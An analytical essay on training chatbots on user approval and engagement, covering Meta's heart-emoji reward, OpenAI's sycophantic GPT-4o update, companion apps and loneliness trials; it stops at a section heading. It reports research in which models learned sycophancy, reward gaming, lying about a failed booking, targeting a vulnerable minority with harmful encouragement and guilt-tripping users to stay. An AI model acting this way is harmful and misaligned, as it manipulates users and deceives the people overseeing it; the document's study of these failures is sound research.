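After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually have it write replies, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores traditionally reflect the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Users' ratings are cheaper and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how their team at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that people can add to Meta AI's replies:

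1. They collected a million replies, each with the conversation before it and a label for whether the user had added a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they included extra examples until hearts made up a tenth of the data.
2. They trained a model on these examples to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. A model that supplies scores for training in this way is a reward model.
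3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the best one more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot close to its original version.
4. Two other reward models, based on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Weights set how much each of the three objectives counted, much as they do in a recommender's value formula.

The team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested three versions on real users.

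| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes increased because people often add a heart when they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. One of the trained versions answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

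These goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. Per 100,000 replies, the version with the highest weight got about 28 more hearts than the baseline and used "bye" in about 2,080 more replies. If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for only two of the 28. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warmer tone may well help someone who is upset, but hearts don't measure whether it did. Developers can also count goodbyes much more easily than replies that cheerfully support a bad decision.

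### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI also added users' ratings to the training for an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

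The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

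The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, usage and preferences between paired replies with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But a trial that measures approval tends to count flattery as an improvement, just as a reward for approval does, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward. Meta's Reels test had a similar weakness.

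Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

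OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, on 2 May, put more emphasis on the combination of changes. Neither compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, so the reward probably contributed to the problem, but this isn't proven. Neither explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. If it used retention, it might still reward flattery, since people may come back for more of it. OpenAI also made a more concrete commitment to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, which might have stopped this one.

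### Targeting a susceptible minority

Williams and colleagues had already shown, with simulated users, that training on approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. Other language models played the users and rated replies from Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. The researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
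|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

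Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 10% and 80%.

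| What the chatbot does | Average approval if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.2% |
| Gives everyone harmful encouragement | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80.2% |

If the chatbot can't tell which users are susceptible, harmful encouragement raises average approval only when more than 58% of them are. Encouraging only the susceptible users, when the chatbot can identify them, raises approval however few there are. The company would see approval rise by one percentage point, which would look like a modest improvement. Paid annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves as they chat.

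The researchers tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but none of the four filters they tried was clearly best. With filtering, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying about the booking but learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Adding standard safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer too confident. When only 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

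These experiments can't show how many real people reward harmful replies, because the researchers decided what their simulated users would like. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. But the original model behaved well in most of the settings, and nobody told it to deceive or target anyone, so the experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist. Similar behaviour appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of the original.

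### What real users approve of

Ordinary people do seem to reward sycophancy, a mild form of feedback gaming. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. The 2025 preprint of the same title describes an experiment in which 800 people were randomly assigned to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

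People rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A company that used either ratings or intended return as its target would therefore have preferred the sycophantic version. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised, and some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. But one person's account isn't enough to establish that, and the sycophantic version's replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

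In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated. They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that conspirators were following them. In others, it wrote messages to the user's partner that the user seemed to send word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

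This finding is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who have such conversations may be more generous raters, and potential for distortion isn't the same as harm. A reward model also doesn't necessarily copy the bias in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained in Anthropic's style to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were.

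### What session length rewards

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too soon because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. Rewarding session length would instead push a chatbot to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when people try to leave.

"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" audited six popular companion apps. GPT‑4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps sometimes responded with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. This happened after 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. It never happened on Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation.

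The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
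|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

If a system were maximising session length, any of the five manipulative replies would score higher than a polite farewell, and the promise of "one more thing" would score highest by a wide margin. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a repeat test of that reply with another 1,160 people, curiosity rose from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. Some of the other replies kept people there partly by making them angry enough to object. In a sample of participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated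 that they wanted to leave.

A guardrail based on people's intention to quit would catch the pretend grab and the neediest plea, but it would miss the most effective tactic, which didn't significantly increase that intention. Recognising the tactic offers some protection, though. Curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived manipulative intent, according to Harvard VPAL's research summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026).

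The extra time was short, at most 82 seconds on average, and some paid participants may have thought that hearing the chatbot out was part of the task. People attached to a companion might react more strongly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that pleas to stay exploit the user's wish to look after the chatbot. The experiment gives this little support, since guilt did not explain why people stayed and the neediest of the five pleas kept them for the shortest time. But it was a weak test, because participants spent only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot and such a bond may take months to form.

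The audit doesn't show that any company trained its chatbot on session length. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can also pick up manipulative behaviour from the human writing they imitate. Possessive lovers, for example, are familiar characters in fiction. But a company that compared versions of its app by session length would tend to keep these replies wherever they came from.

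### When approval is informative

Companies still have reason to consider approval. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of the user still being active in the second week. Replies that earned hearts also tended to score well for helpfulness. This is modest evidence of value, because people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, whether or not the replies help them.

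Approval seems most informative when the chatbot hasn't been trained to earn it. Before Meta trained any version on hearts, its reward model's scores for ten versions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users later gave them. The model therefore predicted approval well, but this doesn't show that approval tracked wellbeing. Once training rewarded hearts, goodbyes nearly tripled even at the lower weight. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that also score highly on helpfulness, so that a cheerful farewell couldn't make up for a useless reply, but they had not yet tested this.

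Approval is also more informative when people can see the result of what they are rating. Someone who has baked a loaf from a chatbot's recipe can judge the recipe, but the simulated travellers couldn't see that their booking had failed. The Claude ratings offer some evidence of this from real users. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations where people had acted on Claude's advice and there were signs that this went against their values. Many of these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret to identify these conversations, which partly explains the low ratings, but the ratings do show that people will rate a chatbot lower once they see the harm.

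Asking for a rating the next day might capture regrets that an immediate thumbs-up would miss, if the person came back to answer. It would be less useful for people who had come to believe something false, because most of them still expressed belief rather than regret, even when they had acted on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Their conversations also received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

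## Trials of companion chatbots and of going without ChatGPT

Ratings and session length describe individual conversations, but someone can enjoy every conversation with a chatbot and still be as lonely after a month as at the start. To test for lasting effects, most research teams gave people a chatbot to talk to every day for several weeks, while one paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it. Between them, the trials measured loneliness, contact with other people and mood, which did not change together.

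### Relief just after a chat

Companion chatbots score best on surveys that people answer within minutes of a conversation. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. People who used a companion every day for a week got some relief from each session, but it did not build up over the week.

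Suppose Omar rates his loneliness at 50 out of 100 before each evening's chat and 43 afterwards, and is back at 50 by the next evening. A company that asks him only after chats will record 43 every night, seven points lower than a similar man without the app. The relief is real and may be worth having each evening. But to find out whether Omar is becoming less lonely over time, the company has to ask him when he hasn't just used the app.

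### A chatbot, a stranger and word games

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Every day, some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be consistently supportive, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. However, students' negative mood fell right after they talked to Sam, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026).

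The human partner had some advantages over Sam besides being human. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, which Sam could not do. Removing these advantages would make the comparison of conversations fairer but the test of companionship less realistic, since meeting a friend's friends is part of how a friend helps a lonely student.

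Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play solitary word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which a questionnaire measured by asking about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life.

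On days 7 and 14, the Replika group did report a greater need for someone to talk to than the word-game group, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5. By day 21, the groups no longer differed significantly. A company would find this measure hard to interpret, because someone who wants to talk may phone a friend or open the app again.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust what users say a companion has done for them. The more human people thought Replika was, the more they said it had improved their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But their social health scores were not significantly linked to how human they thought it was. A survey asking users whether Replika had helped their friendships might therefore mostly measure how human they found it.

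*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), reported some effects, but these do not appear in the revised abstract.

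People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, so this doesn't establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. For example, someone whose partner has just moved out will probably be lonelier that month and also chat more, whatever effect the chatbot has. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

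These trials were too small to rule out modest effects. By the rule n ≈ 16 / d², where n is the number of people per group and d is the difference in standard deviations (SD), the peer trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.40 SD between two of its groups, the Replika trial about 0.45 SD, and Fang and colleagues' trial about 0.22 SD between two of its three formats. These estimates don't adjust for people's earlier answers. Leaving Facebook improved mood by 0.06 SD, and these trials could have missed a companion chatbot's effect on loneliness even if it were several times that size.

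A companion app may do better if its designers aim at wellbeing. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who received a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. The result would be more convincing if the control group had also had an activity, such as word games.

### Warmer and colder versions of one model

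The most precise of these trials tested how friendly a chatbot should be. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector, that separates warm replies that seek a relationship from cold, formal ones. They then added a multiple of it:

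New internal state = usual internal state + λ × steering vector

The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was coldest at −1. Participants could not easily change its manner by talking to it, whereas users often can when a developer sets the manner with written instructions.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows use scales of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the month |
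|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood just after a chat | 2.5 points higher | Declined with the warm versions |
| How helpful the chatbot was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose, and faster with the warm versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured at the start and end |
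| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 SD | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | 0.04 SD, not significant | Measured at the start and end |

Warmth therefore made people enjoy the chats more, at least at first, and want more of them, with no detectable benefit to their health. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so even an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook is unlikely. But the comparison measures only the effect of warmth, so the result would also be zero if warm and cold chatbots helped people equally or harmed them equally.

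People found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a λ of about 0.5, and liked it less when it was warmer than that. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. A company that adjusted warmth to maximise ratings would move towards 0.5, where attachment is also strongest, and the ratings would not show that users' social and emotional health had stayed the same.

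Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependence in the 23% of participants who grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The estimate is fragile because it relies on each person's trend across four weekly reports of sadness. Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and they could have been sorry to lose it without depending on it.

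The researchers also randomised what people talked about. After a month, those who had discussed personal and emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated UK policy, by 0.06 SD. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, while the policy group's was 0.09 SD better than that separate group's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations didn't harm people but may have taken the place of something more useful. This is tentative, because they did not randomly assign people to the single session, and the interval they report for the 0.09 (from 0.08 to 0.25) is so lopsided that one of the figures may be wrong.

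### Studies that followed users for a year

Four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to change someone's social life. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

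Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They caution against drawing strong conclusions because the analysis was exploratory. Folk also told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be increasing both their chatbot use and their loneliness.

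Comparing people with their own earlier answers controls for lasting differences between them, such as shyness, but not for events in their lives. A woman who moves to a new city in March may start talking to a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in June, once the novelty of the city has worn off. The move caused both her chatbot use and her loneliness, even though the chatbot use came first.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey also spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues propose that the chatbots took the place of human contact, and estimate the effect by multiplying two links. One SD more intensive use went with 0.17 SD less time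 with people, and one SD more time with people went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024 SD

They conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbots and lower wellbeing, because the link was not statistically significant after allowing for contact. But the remaining link was −0.06 SD. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that reduced contact explains a little under 30% of the total link.

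The direction of causation is uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues proposed that in-person contact connects chatbot use to wellbeing, but they asked about contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the other two. Their data would fit a man who neglects his friends for Character.AI, but would fit equally well a man who falls out with his friends, feels miserable and turns to the app for company. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Also, 63% of the original sample did not return, and the heaviest users and the people with the highest wellbeing were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only using what they knew about those who left.

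A study of Reddit posts has similar problems. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts in the year before they joined a Replika forum with those in the year after. Relative to matched users, they wrote more about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and grief. But matching users on their past posts can't account for a bereavement they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone may join a Replika forum because a parent is dying, then post about their grief six months later.

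### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Randomly assigning people to give up a chatbot avoids these problems. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports an experiment by researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, who recruited 625 American adults between May and July 2026. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. They took the idea of a short break for the control group from the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments.

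A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had kept to the rules throughout. Participants answered five surveys, with short daily questions in between about their mood, their work and the people they had seen.

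The effects below are in SD, and compare how the two groups changed from the start.

| Measure | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| People seen each day (daily questions) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day (daily questions) | +0.13 | 0.077 |
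| Time spent working each day (daily questions) | −0.05 | 0.576 |

People who went without AI felt less lonely. They also saw more people, an effect that was not clear on average over the two weeks but grew as the days went by. Neither their emotional state nor a broader measure of wellbeing changed significantly. Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

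Participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers therefore think ChatGPT may reduce contact with other people by making it unnecessary to ask them for help. Without it, some participants asked a relative for a recipe or talked through ideas with a colleague. But only 8% of participants' written comments mentioned turning to people in this way, while 19% described seeking out more company in general and 9% mentioned free time or fewer distractions.

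An exploratory analysis found that people who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end of the trial, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the researchers randomised ChatGPT use, not socialising, so the link may also arise because people who feel less lonely find it easier to go out.

### How well the ChatGPT result holds up

The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. A single survey of that many people would usually miss an effect of 0.10 SD, but the researchers questioned everyone repeatedly, which made their estimate more precise. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 SD and about a 60% chance of detecting one of 0.10 SD. An estimate had to reach 0.09 SD to be significant, so the true effect may well be smaller than the one reported.

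The evidence for the effect on loneliness is also close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had named loneliness and emotional state in advance as separate hypotheses, so they did not correct for testing both. Doubling the p-value to allow for two tests would give 0.056. They had also planned to compare the first and last surveys, but used all five instead. They report an estimate of similar size from the final survey, but one survey is less precise than five, so that estimate might not have been significant.

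At the follow-up, the researchers still had 233 of the 306 people in the two-week group (76%) but only 209 of the 319 in the one-day control group (66%). The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71, which gave the control group less reason to stay. If the bonus kept some people who would otherwise have left, about 14% of those remaining in the two-week group, or 32 people, have no counterpart in the control group. To create the whole gap of 0.16 SD, those 32 would have to be about 1.2 SD less lonely than the rest, after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. Dropout could easily have exaggerated the result, but it is unlikely to have produced all of it.

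The estimated benefit rose from 0.10 SD to 0.16 SD after the trial ended, but this is not good evidence that the benefit grew. The follow-up estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 SD, so both figures are compatible with an unchanged effect, and the two estimates come from slightly different groups of respondents.

It is somewhat puzzling that the benefit lasted at all, because it is unclear whether people kept using AI less. The two-week group said they were still using it much less than the control group, by 0.43 SD, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Use may still have fallen, since the records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT. Alternatively, the two-week group may have overstated how much their use had changed, in which case they may have done the same when asked about loneliness. The lack of any clear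 improvement in mood is some evidence against this, because people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted would probably have said they felt happier too, though they would have had less reason to if they believed specifically that AI isolates people.

The researchers did not find larger gains from giving up ChatGPT among heavier users, although we would expect them if ChatGPT replaces human contact. People with older accounts did gain more, which the researchers think may be because ChatGPT had become part of their routines. That is possible, but a single comparison of this kind, with a p-value of 0.021, could well be luck.

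The study provides little evidence about companion chatbots. Someone who can no longer ask ChatGPT for recipes may phone a relative for one instead. But losing a companion they talk to every night means losing the conversation itself, which may lead them to see more people or make them lonelier, especially in the first two weeks. People that attached may also have refused the $40 a week, which would have kept them out of the trial.

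### Loneliness and time with other people as signals

Loneliness fell over a period of weeks when people had more contact with each other, which happened when students texted a peer and when people gave up ChatGPT. It mostly didn't change in trials that only introduced a chatbot or changed how the chatbot behaved. Mood improved within minutes of a chat, but two weeks without ChatGPT didn't measurably change it.

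That last result doesn't show that mood was unaffected. If the deactivation trial measured mood about as precisely as loneliness, it would have detected an improvement of 0.06 SD, the effect of leaving Facebook, only about a quarter of the time. At the follow-up, the two-week group's emotional state was 0.08 SD better (p = 0.29). A company running a trial of this size would have found a problem with its product if it tracked loneliness, but not if it tracked only mood.

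Detecting effects on loneliness still takes many participants. Judging by the precision of the deactivation trial, a company would need about 500 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10 SD if it surveyed each person five times, or about 1,600 if it surveyed them once. It would also have to choose its questions in advance, because Folk and Dunn got different results from a single question and a broader scale.

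A question about how close users feel to a chatbot can't replace a measure of loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more care and belonging from the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. The survey measured people only once, so it can't show how the bond affected them.

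Questions about contact with people have a practical advantage over ratings of friendships or loneliness. A companion chatbot may change the standards by which its users make those ratings, but it is less likely to change how many people they remember having lunch with. A count of contacts can still mislead, because a nurse may see forty patients in a shift and have nobody to talk to at home. The deactivation study measured satisfaction with social interactions as well as their number, which helps to separate the amount of contact from its quality.

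Zhang and colleagues point out that when a user gives time to a companion instead of to friends or family, those people lose companionship too. They aren't in the survey, however. If a man stops phoning his brother in the evenings because he talks to a chatbot instead, the chatbot company can ask him whether he is lonely, but it has no way of asking his brother. Researchers could survey both in a trial that assigned whole families or groups of friends to use a companion.

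## Which signals hold up when a system optimises them

A signal can describe wellbeing fairly well and stop doing so once a system maximises it. This can happen in at least five ways:

- The system picks whatever the signal overrates, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned that farewells attract hearts.
- The system changes what people want or how they judge it, as sycophantic chatbots did when they left people surer that they had been right.
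- Creators adapt, as a Polish party said it did when Facebook began to reward comments.
- The company picks convenient wording or withholds results, as former employees say Facebook did with "good for the world" and as school districts allege Meta did with Project Mercury.
- The people who answer differ from those who don't, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, where the heaviest users were less likely to come back.

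These problems need different remedies. A bigger survey, for example, won't fix a misleading question.

### Choosing what the signal overrates

Any proxy is part wellbeing and part error, so the items with the highest scores tend to have both high wellbeing and large errors in their favour. If the proxy and wellbeing both follow bell curves, and both are measured in SD, the size of the problem is easy to calculate:

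Average wellbeing of the chosen items = correlation × their average proxy score

With a correlation of 0.3, the results are:

| Items chosen | Average proxy score (SD) | Average wellbeing (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 1.2 |

A platform that trusted its proxy would overstate the benefit more than threefold, and about one in five of the items in the top 1% would be worse for wellbeing than the average item. Within the top 1%, the proxy's correlation with wellbeing drops to about 0.1, so it is nearly useless for telling the best items apart. But choosing more strictly still helps, and the average wellbeing of these items is well above normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign form of the law.

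The benign result depends on very large errors being very rare, as they are in a bell curve. Comment counts have what statisticians call a heavy tail, where most posts get a few comments and an occasional one gets 16,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens when the errors have a heavy tail but the true goal can only range from 0 to 1. As the selection gets stricter, the selected items' average value on the true goal rises at first, then falls back to that of an item picked at random. This happens because the goal contributes at most 1 point to a score of 50, so the rest is error, and a bad item is almost as likely as a good one to have an error that large.

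El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this case to derive a rough rule for how strictly a system can safely select items. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, the system should keep at least the top 14% of items. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed shows a few dozen posts out of thousands, and one platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If the errors in such a system had heavy tails, most of its selection would do nothing to advance the goal.

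Selecting items by a signal does harm only if the signal's largest errors fall on the worst items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average value of the goal can then fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which it falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so the shape of the tail isn't enough to predict harm. The proofs can't establish whether real feeds meet this condition, but an internal Facebook analysis hints that its feed did. The analysis, cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, found that posts in the top 1% or 2% by reach were especially likely to be rated "bad for the world". These results modestly favour ranking by answers on a five-point scale instead of by counts, because one answer can be wrong by at most four points.

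El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a user whose stated preference drifts towards whatever they have already seen. Each recommendation is a number, and the user's own taste is 0.2. After each one, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm takes a step in that direction. What the user asks for depends on:

Stated preference = (a × own taste + sum of items seen) / (a + number of items seen)

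The smaller the parameter *a* is, the more easily the user is swayed. The designers assume that *a* is 50 when it is actually 5, and they compare 100,000 algorithms that differ only in the size of their steps. Across these algorithms, estimated satisfaction has a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. But the algorithm with the highest estimate achieves an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best of the 100,000 achieves 56,539.

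The scoring rule makes the failure look dramatic because a small misjudgement loses nearly all the points. A recommendation 0.01 away from the stated preference earns about 9,100 points, while one 0.1 away earns about 100. The "real" score also rewards closeness to the swayed preference, not to the user's own taste. The simulation therefore shows that a high correlation guarantees little, but it doesn't show how often real systems fail this badly.

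### Systems that change what people want

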